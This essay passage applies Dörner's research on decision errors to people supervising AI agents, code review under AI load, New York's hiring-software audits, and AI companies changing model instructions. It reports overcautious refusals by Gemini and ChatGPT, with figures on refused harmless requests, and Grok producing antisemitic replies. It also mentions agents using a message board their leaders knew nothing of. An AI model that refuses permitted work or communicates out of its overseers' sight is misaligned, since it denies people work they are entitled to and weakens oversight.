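People may misjudge how often they switch context. *Evolving with AI* (2026) compares a survey of developers with logs of their work. Of the survey respondents, 53.2 per cent said that AI tools had not changed how often they switched context, and the rest were split fairly evenly between more and less. In the logs, context switches rose by about 6.4 a month among AI users and fell by about 7.6 a month among non-users. Both trends were slight, and neither shows whether the switches did any harm.

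*Switch-SWE* (2026) tested seven coding agents and found that their completion rate fell by an average of 11.5 percentage points when they had to switch between unfinished tasks. The agents confused the requirements of different tasks and lost track of where they had been. An operator who jumps between problems within one agent's session can therefore make the agent perform worse, besides forgetting things themselves.

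Long and colleagues also ran an experiment that bears on Dörner's finding about fronts. Sixteen developers each worked on two small software projects, with six tasks and 20 minutes for each project. On one of them they had a tool that showed which tasks depended on each other, recorded every session and signalled when an agent needed help. With the tool, they ran more agents at their busiest moment, 3.25 instead of 2.31 on average, and completed 5.69 of the six tasks instead of 4.19. Yet they agreed less that they were switching rather than making progress (2.25 instead of 3.81 on a seven-point scale).

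Like Dörner's good mayors, these developers did more things at once and finished more of them. The tool combined planning aids with monitoring, so nobody can tell which part helped. The tasks were also short, and participants did not have to review the code. Participants could see better where help was needed, but their ratings of how well they could redirect an agent hardly changed.

### When the queue decides

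When a developer switches tasks to answer an agent's question, or a reviewer opens the next item on a list, the system imposes the switch, whereas the people Dörner described left problems because they were not getting anywhere.

Being forced to switch between problems has its own dangers. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners decide what agents may do, one interviewee paid less attention to permission requests as they became familiar, and time pressure reduced attention further. An operator who always answers the latest alert is also in effect running a repair service, fixing whichever problem the alerts make most conspicuous.

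OpenAI's repair after the outage of 5 July 2026 partly resembles thematic vagabonding, since staff dealt with the fault that had stopped their work and soon restarted the tests. But the leaders in charge did not know about the agents' message board, so they never chose to deal with the more noticeable fault instead of the board.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) has the best numbers on an overloaded queue. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month. A pull request is a proposed code change, which a colleague normally reviews before it is merged.

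He and colleagues analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. Because developers started using AI at different times, the researchers could compare how each one's output changed after starting with how output changed over the same months among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same. Output per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3 pull requests a month, a factor of 2.09. AI caused only part of this rise, and the researchers' main estimate of its effect is a factor of 1.46. This estimate is uncertain because developers chose when and how heavily to use the tools.

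The company's total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold, so the load on each reviewer roughly doubled.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |
| A human review containing a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |

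The typical reviewer still wrote about three reviews with comments a month, while approvals without comments roughly doubled. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, so quality did not suddenly collapse, although He and colleagues warn that this figure would miss slower damage. They also consider the company an unusually favourable case because it did not limit spending on AI tools.

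The reviewers responded to the load by giving many items less attention, which is not vagabonding. He and colleagues measured how much people reviewed, but not how they moved between items. The reviewers also did not leave half-finished work around the company, because an approval closes an item whether or not anyone has thought about it. The chief technology officer's goal was specific, with a number and a deadline, but it did not cover reviewing, where the problems appeared, so making a goal precise does not help with whatever it leaves out.

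A wider survey of 224 organisations, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), supports the same conclusion. It looks separately at contributors it calls "fleet operators". The share of their pull requests that another person reviewed fell from about 50 per cent in early 2024 to under 30 per cent. Among repositories active throughout, it fell only to 40 per cent, so part of the decline probably comes from a changing mix of projects.

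### Scoring an operator as Dörner scored a mayor

None of these studies records whether people left a task because it was failing, and no published study of people supervising AI agents seems to have measured this. It is therefore unknown whether operators vagabond in Dörner's sense. The data to find out probably already exist, because the software that runs agents can log each instruction and approval with a timestamp.

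A researcher could begin with Dörner's correlation, using the log to count how often an operator intervened in each area of the work on Monday and again on Tuesday. The areas would have to be lasting ones, such as payments or search, rather than individual tasks. Housing was always an area of government in Lohhausen, but coding tasks end, and an operator who finished three on Monday and began three others on Tuesday would look like a vagabond. The count should also leave out approvals without comment, because otherwise it would largely reflect which requests were in the queue rather than where the operator chose to intervene.

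The correlation would still not show why the operator moved. To find out, the researcher would have to record whether, just before each departure, the agent was still working, another agent had called, the task was done, or the latest attempt had failed. The most useful measure is the share of failures after which the operator left without a call from elsewhere and never came back. Suppose an operator leaves a task 12 times after 20 failed attempts and returns to only 3 of those tasks. The abandonment rate after failure is 9 in 20, or 45 per cent. If the same operator also leaves 12 times during 20 ordinary waits and returns 11 times, the rate there is 5 per cent. Counting switches alone would not distinguish the two situations, since the operator leaves 12 times in each.

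Researchers in other fields have developed some of the measures needed. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) studies customer-service staff at Alibaba who handle several chats at once. It uses message times to work out how long an employee spends away from each chat. *Omo* (2026) plans an experiment on people who return to AI agents' work after a break. It counts a return as correct only if the person can state the original goal, explain what has changed and give a suitable next instruction, not merely open the right window.

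Auditors could be scored the same way, with lines of inquiry in place of tasks, if they log the questions they open and close. In both jobs, people would also have to log a short reason whenever they deliberately drop a problem. Otherwise the log wouldn't show whether they had a good reason to drop it or were just discouraged.

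## Retreating into a manageable detail (encapsulation)

Some of Dörner's participants settled on one small problem they could handle and stayed with it while neglecting the large ones. Schaub calls this encapsulation (*Einkapselung*) and says it often sets in when people have become so unsure of themselves that they dare to tackle only small problems.

### The telephone boxes

One participant, acting as mayor of a simulated town, became concerned with how old people could keep in touch with others. The mayor precisely calculated the average walking time to every existing telephone box, then used a ruler to decide where to put new ones. This left no time to plan solutions to the town's main problems.

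The work may have been worthwhile, since old people without a telephone at home needed a phone box they could walk to. It was also more appealing than tackling unemployment, because distances stay the same while someone measures them and the calculation comes to an end. A mayor who tries to create jobs can work at it for three sittings and still see unemployment rise.

Schaub takes the case from another author's summary of Dörner's book. He doesn't say how the town fared or how many other mayors did anything similar, so the case shows how far a retreat can go but not how common it was.

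### Encystment, entrenchment and flight

The behaviour has several names in English, and it has some close relatives.

| Name | What the person does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Encapsulation, or encystment | Treats a small part of the task in great detail and neglects the main problems | The telephone boxes |
| Horizontal flight | Withdraws to a familiar corner of the task | The telephone boxes again |
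| Entrenchment | Collects far more detail than the decision needs | Long preparation in MORO, described below |
| A subgoal that becomes an end in itself | Puts everything into one step and forgets what it was for | A dam meant to irrigate fields |
| Vertical flight | Withdraws to an imagined world in which every plan works | A strategy that nobody tests against events |

The psychologist James Reason took the idea over from Dörner and called it "encystment". Horizontal flight is hard to tell apart from encapsulation, and Schaub counts the telephone boxes as an example of flight. "Flight" adds only that the person is getting away from something.

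"Entrenchment" is more confusing. Dörner and Güss use it to mean collecting too much information, but Schaub's *dogmatische Verschanzung*, which also translates as "entrenchment", means denying information that contradicts one's beliefs. That is a different error, and a person can make it while working on the most important problem.

Unlike the telephone boxes, the dam mattered at the start. An aid worker who wants better irrigation has good reason to build one. The mistake comes later, when the aid worker puts all their energy into building and loses track of the region's other needs. Schaub thinks this happens particularly under time pressure.

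One team running CHOCO FINE, the simulated chocolate firm, drew up a detailed production and sales strategy with many medium- and long-term goals, but could not adapt it to what then happened in the market. Dörner and Güss call this horizontal flight because the team fled into planning, which it could control. The example would fit equally well under vertical flight, since the plan described a market that the team had only imagined.

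### Ninety minutes before the first decision

Some groups in MORO, the simulation of herders in the Sahel, had three hours to govern for 24 simulated months. They spent the first 90 minutes gathering information before making any decisions. That left them less than four minutes for each month, instead of the seven and a half that an even pace would have given them.

Learning about a place before changing it is sensible, especially if overgrazing can do permanent damage there. But Dörner and Güss object that nobody can collect all the information about such a system and that most of it has no bearing on the decisions at hand. They also point out that participants need to know how things develop over time, and those data don't exist at the beginning. A group that wants to know how quickly the herd grows has to let some months pass.

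The chocolate firm makes eight kinds of chocolate and sells them in 23 districts of Vienna, so a single month produces 184 sales figures. Dörner and Güss think it is enough to know where the firm sells most and least, and then to look at the customers in those places. They admit that finding the right level of detail is very difficult, because the important part of the system keeps changing.

Dörner and Güss suspect that participants filled in tables because they knew how to do that but not how to run the firm. Collecting information also feels like important work and provides an excuse if things go wrong, since nobody could have learned everything in time. This is an interpretation, and Dörner and Güss do not report whether the groups that prepared for 90 minutes governed worse than the others. These groups may have been studying the main problems, only for too long. They avoided deciding,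 so the case is related to encapsulation but is not a pure example of it.

### One fire out of three

A participant acting as fire commander in WINFIRE, the forest-fire simulation, is a clearer example. Fires break out in different places, and some go out by themselves while others spread with the wind. The participant announced that he would deal with one fire first. He sent trucks and helicopters to it and cut down trees to contain it. Meanwhile, two other fires started and spread towards the nearby cities, and one grew too large for his units to control.

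Dörner and Güss think it unlikely that he failed to see the other fires, because fires show up bright yellow and red against the dark green forest. They suggest that he stayed with the fire he could manage because he could watch himself succeeding there, while three fires at once might have overwhelmed him. But they cannot know this from watching him. A commander might also stay because he mistakenly believes that a half-extinguished fire will flare up again, and that would not be a retreat.

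### Choosing by the chance of success

In Schaub's account of this behaviour, frustrated decision-makers stop choosing tasks by importance and urgency and instead choose the ones they are most likely to succeed at, so they forget what they ought to do. Dörner and Güss think that people do this to protect their sense of competence, an explanation that a later section examines.

The chance of success does belong in the decision, as one consideration among several. In this invented example, a mayor has three problems that would each take the same time:

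| Problem | Importance (out of 10) | Chance of success | Importance × chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment | 10 | 30% | 3.0 |
| Housing | 8 | 40% | 3.2 |
| Telephone boxes | 1 | 95% | 0.95 |

A mayor who looks only at importance starts with unemployment, and one who multiplies importance by the chance of success starts with housing. Only a mayor who ignores importance starts with the telephone boxes. Discouragement alone would not lead a mayor to start there, because even if a run of failures halved the estimated chances for unemployment and housing, their products would be 1.5 and 1.6, still well above the product for the telephone boxes.

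The same rule leads to thematic vagabonding when the task that looked easiest turns out to be hard. If the task is as easy as it looked, and there is always another walking time to calculate, the person has no reason to move on to a different task.

### When concentrating is right

Concentrating on one thing is often the right choice. Schaub says that under time pressure it is better to deal only with what matters most. Dörner's successful mayors were also persistent and went into detail, so neither habit is a sign of encapsulation.

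The two differ in whether the person still watches the rest of the system, which Schaub calls *Hintergrundkontrolle*, or background monitoring. He remarks that dangerous developments may be unexpected without being unforeseeable. If the mayor with the ruler had asked for the unemployment figures every simulated month and put the ruler down when they rose, the town would have lost little more than some time to the telephone boxes.

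If Dörner and Güss are right, the fire commander saw the other fires and carried on. Watching the background is not quite enough, then, because what people see there also has to be able to change what they do. A researcher could check both in the recordings by counting a mayor's questions about other areas and noting whether bad answers ever led to a change of priority.

An operator who works with one coding agent while another waits with an urgent question resembles the fire commander. However, the developer studies in the previous section do not show whether people stay with an agent because its task is easier, so it is unclear whether this is the same error. Auditing is a more plausible counterpart, because an auditor usually has to choose a few things to measure, and some are much easier to measure than others. This is an inference, since Dörner's group never studied auditors.

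### What New York's auditors have to calculate

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has barred employers from using some hiring software unless an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the results and tell applicants about the software.

*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) explains how to calculate an impact ratio. For a tool that selects applicants, the auditor finds the share of each group that the tool advances, then divides each share by the highest one. The groups are the sexes, the racial and ethnic categories used in federal reporting, and combinations of the two. If 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance, the ratio for women is 0.4/0.5, or 0.8.

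That is exactly the limit in the "four-fifths rule", a rule of thumb US federal agencies use in discrimination cases. A ratio below 0.8 suggests that a tool may disadvantage a group. Local Law 144 does not require any particular ratio, so an employer can publish a bad one and keep using the tool.

When a tool scores applicants instead of selecting them, the auditor calculates what share of each group scored above the median. This is easy to calculate but may have little to do with how the employer uses the scores. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply and the employer interviews the 20 with the highest scores. If 52 men and 48 women score above the median, the impact ratio is 0.92. If the top 20 are 14 men and 6 women, the impact ratio for interviews is 0.43, but the auditor does not have to calculate it.

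### What the calculation leaves out

The required figures cover race and sex but not age, disability or pregnancy. They also cover each tool separately, although an applicant may go through several tools and then a human interview. They do not measure whether the software picks people who can do the job.

Auditors may leave out groups that make up less than 2 per cent of the data, because ratios for very small groups are unreliable. In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) found that reports omitted 20 per cent of impact ratios for this reason, mostly those of Indigenous groups.

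Audits can also miss a disparity when applicants do not state their race or sex. In an invented case, 50 of 100 men and 42 of 100 women advance, which gives a ratio of 0.84, above the four-fifths threshold. Another 40 applicants did not state their sex, and 15 of them advanced. If that group included 12 of 20 men and 3 of 20 women who advanced, the true ratio is 0.73. Gerchick and colleagues examined 116 audits and concluded that missing data of this kind could often hide a ratio below four-fifths. They also criticise audits that use test data or combine data in ways that readers cannot follow.

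### Who publishes an audit

In autumn 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers, spending up to half an hour on each. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York at the time, 14 had posted an audit. The sample came largely from firms that hire Cornell graduates, so the findings apply less to other kinds of work.

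The other employers did not necessarily break the law, which applies only if an employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including human ones. Employers judge this for themselves, so two firms with identical software can reach different answers. Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance", meaning that an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer needed one. Of the 26 employers that answered their enquiries, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

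Only nine of the 386 published impact ratios were below 0.8, by the paper's count. (It also gives the share above 0.8 as 96 per cent, which does not quite match, but nearly all passed either way.) Auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, would fail. Several said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. The good results may therefore reflect which audits employers publish more than how hiring software performs.

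The New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, reviewed New York City's enforcement of Local Law 144, its AI hiring law, from July 2023 to June 2025, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. The law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the handling of complaints and the accuracy of the city's own checks. According to the website AI Audits USA, city officials had found one problem among 32 companies, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible violations among the same companies.

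Enforcement had relied on complaints, which works poorly for this law because applicants can hardly complain about software they don't know an employer is using. Like Dörner's repair service, an agency that waits for complaints also hears only about the conspicuous faults.

### A retreat or a narrow assignment

Encapsulation requires a person who could have worked on the main problem but chose something easier. The auditors who calculated these ratios may not have done that, since the law specified what to calculate and they did their job by calculating it.

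The law is narrow for other reasons too. Gerchick and colleagues cite research showing that industry lobbying influenced which tools the law covers and which characteristics it leaves out, such as age and disability. Employers also have reasons to learn and publish little. Wright and colleagues put the maximum fine at $547,500 a year ($1,500 a day), whereas a discrimination case based on a published audit could cost far more. Making auditors more confident would not remove these conflicts of interest.

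For an applicant, though, the result is much the same as if an auditor had retreated into a manageable detail, because there is an exact figure for a small part of the question and none for the rest. Readers may also think the figure shows more than it does. Gerchick and colleagues note that when the law took effect, news outlets described it as making companies prove that their software "isn't sexist or racist".

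Illinois's SB 315 will require annual audits from 2028. New York's audits are also annual, so the interval alone is a poor guide to how much an audit will cover. New York's experience suggests looking at who decides whether the law applies, whether auditors can get the data they need, and what happens after a bad result. Collecting the reports in one public place would also help. New York did not do this, and Gerchick's team spent hundreds of hours finding them. Some employers had replaced old audits with new ones at the same web address.

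A contract can limit an audit in the same way as a law. For instance, the remit of METR's investigators at OpenAI left out how the company had handled its own investigation. In a retreat, the auditor narrows the work instead. Suppose a company hires an auditor to find out in two weeks whether its AI agents contacted any outside systems, and the network records turn out to be full of gaps. The auditor could spend the two weeks checking the agents' 400 permission settings and report that all of them were correct. If the company had asked only about the settings, the same report would be complete. To tell the two cases apart, a reader needs the original assignment and a dated record of what the auditor dropped and why.

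## Correcting too much and too soon

People can also fail when they have only one problem and one control. In Dörner's cold-store experiment, participants had to bring the temperature to a set value. Many struggled because the temperature responded late to the control.

### The cold store

In *Heurismen beim Umgang mit einem "einfachen" dynamischen System* ("Rules of Thumb for Dealing with a 'Simple' Dynamic System") (Reichert-Lieberknecht and Dörner, 1987; published in a journal in 1988), participants controlled a refrigerated warehouse by hand, setting a control wheel and watching the temperature.

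Andresen and Schmid explain in *Transfer beim Umgang mit einem einfachen dynamischen System* that the task is simple in that it has one control and one target. But the temperature also changes when nobody touches the wheel, reacts to the wheel after a delay, and does not change at a steady rate. Doctors who adjust blood sugar with insulin and central banks that steer an economy through interest rates face the same kind of delay.

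Strohhecker's *Illuminating the Logic of Stock Management Failure* lists the cold store among the experiments in which people failed at manual control. The cold store had only one dial, so participants could not blame their failure on the kind of complexity a mayor of Lohhausen faced.

Such a delay makes overcorrection likely. When the store is too warm, the participant turns the wheel towards cold, sees no change in temperature, and turns it further, perhaps several times. Then all the cooling takes effect and the store gets too cold.

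### Ten degrees too warm

A small invented example shows how bad this can get. A store is ten degrees too warm. In each period the operator reads the temperature and orders a correction, which changes the temperature once, by the amount ordered, after a lag of two periods. If g is the gap to the target and c the correction ordered, then

gₜ₊₁ = gₜ − cₜ₋₂

An operator who always corrects the whole visible gap orders c = g. The table compares this rule with two others. Positive numbers mean the store is too warm.

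| Period | Corrects the whole gap | Corrects a fifth of the gap | Subtracts corrections still on their way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| 4 | −10 | 6 | 0 |
| 5 | −20 | 4 | 0 |
| 6 | −20 | 2.4 | 0 |
| 7 | −10 | 1.2 | 0 |
| 8 | 10 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 9 | 30 | −0.1 | 0 |
| 10 | 40 | −0.3 | 0 |

By period 2 the first operator has ordered ten degrees of cooling three times, a total of thirty degrees to close a gap of ten. The first ten bring the store to its target, but the other twenty have already been ordered and make it twenty degrees too cold. The operator then orders too much heat for the same reason, and the swings keep growing. In periods 14 and 15 the store is 70 degrees too cold.

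The operator who corrects a fifth of the gap has ordered only six degrees of cooling before the first of it arrives. Later orders shrink as the gap does, and the temperature never falls more than 0.4 degrees below the target.

With this lag, the temperature eventually settles if the operator corrects any share of the gap below about 62 per cent, not only a fifth. Correcting half the gap, however, makes the store 7.5 degrees too cold before it settles. With a lag of four periods, the limit drops to about 35 per cent. The right size of a correction therefore depends on how long corrections take to work, which the operator may not know.

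The third operator does best, by ordering ten degrees once and keeping track of the change that has not yet taken effect. This requires no caution. But it works so well because the operator knows the lag and the exact effect of each order. Participants in the cold store had to find these out while the temperature was also changing by itself, and small corrections are safer for someone in that position.

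### Rules about the wheel

Some participants invented odd rules about the wheel. A sensible person might arrive at such a rule from readings like the first operator's. In period 4 the store is ten degrees too cold, the operator orders heat, and the next reading is colder still. In period 8 it is ten degrees too warm, the operator orders cooling, and it gets warmer. The wheel seems to work backwards in those two periods, but in periods 6 and 7 the operator orders heat and the temperature rises.

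Each reading follows the latest order but shows the effect of an order given two periods earlier. Anyone who pairs each reading with the latest order will find evidence for a rule about the wheel and, soon afterwards, evidence against it. More readings don't help until the person tries pairing them with earlier orders.

A graph of past temperatures might help with that. Andresen and Schmid had 80 people control the cold store for 100 time steps, half with a graph and half without. Everyone had first run a palm house, a greenhouse that behaved the same way but had a different target and starting values, again half with a graph and half without.

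The order of the tasks allowed the researchers to separate two explanations. A graph might spare people from remembering earlier readings, and so help only while they could see it. Or it might help them recognise a pattern and develop a strategy, which they could still use in the cold store. The short published report describes this test but doesn't give its outcome.

### A longer delay, a bigger overshoot

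A drinking experiment gives more direct evidence that delay matters. As Größler and Strohhecker's *Tangible Stock/Flow Experiments* summarises it, Moxnes and Jensen (2009) had high school students make drinking decisions in a simulator, with a target of 0.8 grams of alcohol per litre of blood. When the alcohol took 22 minutes to pass through the stomach, the students overshot the target by 86 per cent on average, reaching about 1.5 grams. When it took four minutes, they overshot by 21 per cent.

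The task stayed the same while the delay changed, so the delay can explain the difference in results without any assumption that the students with the slow stomach were more anxious or more eager to look decisive.

Moxnes and Jensen compared the stomach to a funnel. Someone filling a glass through a funnel has to stop pouring before the water reaches the mark, because the water still in the funnel will run into the glass. Größler and Strohhecker gave this task to 71 business students, using red water and a beaker marked at 98 millilitres. The students could see the water still in the funnel, but on average they did no better than people do in comparable tasks on a computer or on paper. They were also paid to pour quickly, so some may have accepted an overshoot to save time.

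Strohhecker tested 79 students on how quantities build up, and they answered about half of the questions correctly. They also managed stock in a game where products took three weeks to make. Students who understood accumulation better controlled their stock better, but the connection almost vanished once he took intelligence and economic knowledge into account, so a poor understanding of accumulation alone probably doesn't explain why people overcorrect. According to Strohhecker, other experiments show that people misjudge time lags. In one, reported in Sterman's *Misperceptions of Feedback in Dynamic Decision Making* (1989), participants ordered capital goods that arrived only after a construction delay.

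Knowing about a delay may not be enough either. The online summary *The Logic of Failure* describes people who realise that a change is coming and still struggle to wait for it. But Fredrik Elg of Linköping University points out that people manage many delayed processes fairly well outside the laboratory. He thinks they may rely on what usually happens, without learning the actual time lags. Participants in his experiment did not learn the lags. An operator could do the same with routine changes to an AI system and then misjudge an unusual one.

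### Dropping milk chocolate

Some corrections are too large from the start, however long the delay. When milk chocolate sales fell slightly at CHOCO FINE, the simulated firm, one team discussed stopping production altogether.

Dörner and Güss object that sales always vary a little. If monthly sales of each kind of chocolate are normally distributed and average 1,000 boxes, with a standard deviation of 50, milk chocolate will fall to 940 or below in about 12 per cent of months by chance alone. With eight kinds that vary independently, at least one will do this badly in about six months out of ten, so a team that dropped a product each time would soon have none left to sell.

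Dörner and Güss suspect that the team wanted to show its competence. In their reading, the team "punished" the chocolate for the fall in sales as if it were a person, and a bold decision let the members feel they had done something. This is a guess about motives, and Dörner and Güss say only that the team discussed the step. The team may also just have misjudged how much sales normally vary.

Other participants were much harsher. In his 1983 lecture, Dörner reports that some responded to a fall in a factory's production by threatening to execute workers for "sabotage", and others fired workers en masse as punishment. One kind of participant turned a village into a forced-labour camp behind barbed wire. He doesn't say which simulation each case comes from, though the factory would fit Lohhausen.

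Aggressive reactions were significantly more common among participants who performed poorly. As with jumping between problems, the bad results may have come before the aggression, and Dörner's later explanation, the emergency reaction, suggests they did.

Harsh measures can prolong the problem. If a mayor dismisses half the workforce because production has fallen, production will fall further, and anyone who believes sabotage is the cause can take the decline as proof.

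The operator in the cold-store example doesn't need to be emotional to overcorrect, since a simple program following the same rule would produce the same column of numbers. A list of pending corrections would fix the operator's mistake, but it wouldn't help a mayor who wants to punish someone. A second person who has no need to look strong, or a limit on how much one person can change at once, might help the mayor. To find out which kind of mistake someone is making, a researcher could shorten the delay and see whether the corrections get smaller.

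The two can also reinforce each other. Someone who ignores a delay sees their corrections fail repeatedly, and Dörner argues that such failure makes people want to do something forceful.

### Grok's new instructions

Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, replies to users publicly on the social network X. Its standing instructions work like a control wheel, since changing a few lines can alter its replies everywhere.

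In June 2025 Grok told a user that right-wing political violence in the United States had been more frequent and deadlier than left-wing violence since 2016. Musk called this a major fail, accused Grok of parroting the established media, and said he was working on it. On 6 July xAI added lines to Grok's published instructions, telling it to assume that opinions taken from the media were biased and not to avoid politically incorrect claims as long as they were well substantiated.

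On 8 July Grok posted antisemitic replies, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI removed the line about politically incorrect claims and switched off Grok's replies on X.

Musk had objected to an answer about political violence, and it is debatable whether that answer was wrong. The new instructions applied to every controversial subject, so the correction looks larger in scope than the deviation.

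But it may not have caused the outburst. In its apology of 12 July, xAI blamed a separate update to the software around the model, made late on 7 July, that accidentally brought back old instructions. For about 16 hours, these told Grok, among other things, to match the tone of the posts it was answering and not to be afraid of offending politically correct people. If xAI is right, the worst replies were an unforeseen side effect of a software change and not an overcorrection.

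xAI made the second change little more than a day after the first, which left hardly any time to assess the first one. When the replies turned vile, an outsider could not tell which change was to blame. xAI says that it found the responsible lines by experiment, removing parts of the instructions and watching what happened. That is the sort of test the cold-store participants could not run, because they had only one warehouse.

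New instructions affect the next reply, so the delay was in finding out what they did. A company may need thousands of conversations before it sees what a line does in the wrong context. In May, someone changed Grok's instructions without permission, and it started bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. xAI then promised to review changes and monitor Grok around the clock, but stopping the July replies still took most of a day.

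Musk's public rebuke is equally consistent with a wish to look decisive and with ordinary annoyance. Nobody outside xAI knows how staff chose the wording.

### Refusing too much

AI companies face a similar problem when they decide what a model should refuse. A strict model turns away harmless requests, and a lenient one helps with some harmful ones.

A hypothetical service receives 100,000 requests a day, 100 of them harmful. It answers 20 of the harmful requests and refuses 0.5 per cent of the harmless ones, or about 500. After a scandal, the company tightens its rules, and the service then answers 10 harmful requests but refuses 5 per cent of the harmless ones, or about 5,000. Whether this is an overcorrection depends on how serious the harm is. Preventing ten answers about building a weapon may justify refusing 4,500 more harmless requests, but preventing ten rude jokes probably does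 not.

The company also learns of the two kinds of error at different speeds. One harmful answer can make the news within hours. A person whose harmless question is refused may leave without complaining, so the company learns of those refusals slowly. If it tightens the rules again after the next scandal, it may not yet know how many harmless questions the first tightening blocked.

Google admitted to something like this in February 2024, when it stopped its Gemini chatbot from generating images of people three weeks after launching the feature. It had tuned the system to avoid the failures of earlier image generators and to show a range of people, but the system showed a range even where that made no sense, as in historical scenes. Google said the model had also become much more cautious than intended and had refused some harmless requests.

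In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" out of concern for users' mental health, and that this had made it less useful and enjoyable for many people without mental health problems. He said that with new tools in place, OpenAI would relax the restrictions in most cases.

This may have been reasonable. When the possible harm is severe and nobody can measure it yet, it makes sense to start strict and relax later. Outsiders can't tell from a swing from strict to lenient alone whether the company planned it. An auditor could tell if the company had written down, when it tightened the rules, how many wrongful refusals it expected and when it would review the rules.

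### Taking a change back

A mayor of Lohhausen who dismissed half the factory's workers could not go back to the month before, but an AI company can often return to an earlier version of a model, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. It can also stop work while it investigates, as in the 2026 training pauses that a later section discusses.

A company can also limit the damage from a change by giving it to 1 per cent of its users first. If the company picks them at random, the other 99 per cent show what would have happened without the change, because both groups go through the same week. The MORO team had no such comparison when it dealt with the tsetse flies.

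A trial has to last long enough to reveal rare failures. If a new instruction produces a vile reply once in every 10,000, a trial of 10,000 replies has a 37 per cent chance of containing none, since 0.9999 to the power of 10,000 is about 0.37. Reducing that chance to 5 per cent takes about 30,000 replies. An operator under pressure to fix something today may take a first hour without vile replies as success, then extend the change to everyone or make another change.

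Being able to undo changes could even encourage careless ones, since a bad correction seems to do little lasting harm. That is often true for a chatbot's tone, but not for agents that act on other people's systems, because restoring last week's version of OpenAI's agents would not have undone their access to the Medicare portal.

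## Acting without forming or testing a hypothesis

Whether a correction was too large, or did anything at all, depends on what would have happened without it. To judge that, a person needs what Schaub calls a model, a provisional picture of the system's variables and the connections between them. Without one, he argues, nobody can plan sensibly or anticipate side effects. A manager who has never considered that an advertising campaign might change how employees feel about their firm will not notice when it does.

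### What makes a hypothesis usable

A hypothesis is usable if it predicts something that a person can check and that could turn out otherwise. "Insecticide helps against flies" predicts hardly anything, because the number of flies could fall, stay the same, or even rise slightly when an insecticide helps. "Without spraying, the flies would increase by a fifth in a year" gives a number that can be compared with the next count and found to be wrong.

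A plausible hypothesis can still do damage if nobody tests it. One team running CHOCO FINE, the simulated chocolate firm, saw strong demand for nut chocolate and enough production to meet it, but poor sales. The team concluded that the dealers must have had better offers elsewhere. Dörner and Güss report that the factory had made nut chocolate only in the second half of the month, so for two weeks there was none to sell. The production table showed output week by week, so the team could have found this in a minute if it had asked what else might explain the poor sales.

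### No model, or only one cause

According to Schaub, the typical mistake is to form no explicit model and rely on the assumptions one already has. When another chocolate team sold none of one product, a member wanted to cut production. That proposal assumes that demand is fixed and the firm can only adapt to it. If someone had stated this assumption, a colleague might have asked why sales had dropped or whether advertising would help.

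A reductive hypothesis is explicit but traces everything to one cause. Schaub's example is "Communism is to blame for everything." In a passage Schaub quotes, Dörner explains that such a hypothesis is attractive because it saves the work of analysing the connections, and later saves time in gathering information and planning, since only one variable seems to matter. It also has the merit of covering the whole system, unlike a heap of unconnected facts.

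Nobody could govern Lohhausen without ignoring unimportant connections, but ignoring a connection that affects the decision causes problems. A CHOCO FINE team noticed that its bitter chocolate sold very well, inferred that customers really wanted it, and raised the price. But the low price was one of the main reasons customers had been buying it, so sales fell and the firm earned less.

Schaub describes how people may hold on to a reductive hypothesis after a failure by adding a hidden enemy to it. They believe that they did the right thing, but that the CIA, the KGB or the experimenter turned it into a disaster. Because they can blame the enemy for every bad result, no result can count against the hypothesis any more.

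### A method that worked once

Dörner took the word "methodism" from the military theorist Carl von Clausewitz. To illustrate how it begins, Dörner and Güss describe a team whose firm, CHOCO FINE, was selling too little. The team decided that orders were missing and took steps to increase them, and sales rose. When one product later sold badly, the team took the same steps, but they failed because the firm had too few sales representatives. Nobody had looked into that because, as one member put it, they knew how sales worked.

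The measures first succeeded when both sales and demand were low, but the team remembered only that they worked when sales were low. Because both conditions held at once, that single case could not show whether low demand was also necessary. The team found out only when sales were low and demand was not.

Schaub therefore considers success dangerous. People who succeed see no reason to examine what they did, and they begin to apply a method that suited certain circumstances to every problem. He recommends studying the conditions that made a success possible before they change.

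Reusing a method is often reasonable, though. If weak demand explains eight out of ten sales problems, a team that always assumes weak demand will usually be right and can act quickly. Weak demand is therefore a good first guess, but the team should still check the number of sales representatives, which it could look up.

People can learn the same kind of lesson from breaking a safety rule without consequences. Before the Chernobyl disaster in 1986, operators meant to lower the reactor to 25 per cent of its capacity for a test, but it fell below 10 per cent. Dörner and Güss write that such a reactor should never run below 20 per cent, yet the operators went ahead. One reason was time pressure, and another, they suggest, was that earlier breaches of safety rules had probably done no harm. An operator could take each harmless breach as evidence that the rule was overcautious, when it showed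 only that conditions had been favourable that day. The explanation is plausible, but Dörner and Güss reached it by working backwards from a disaster, a method they distrust.

### How people keep a belief safe

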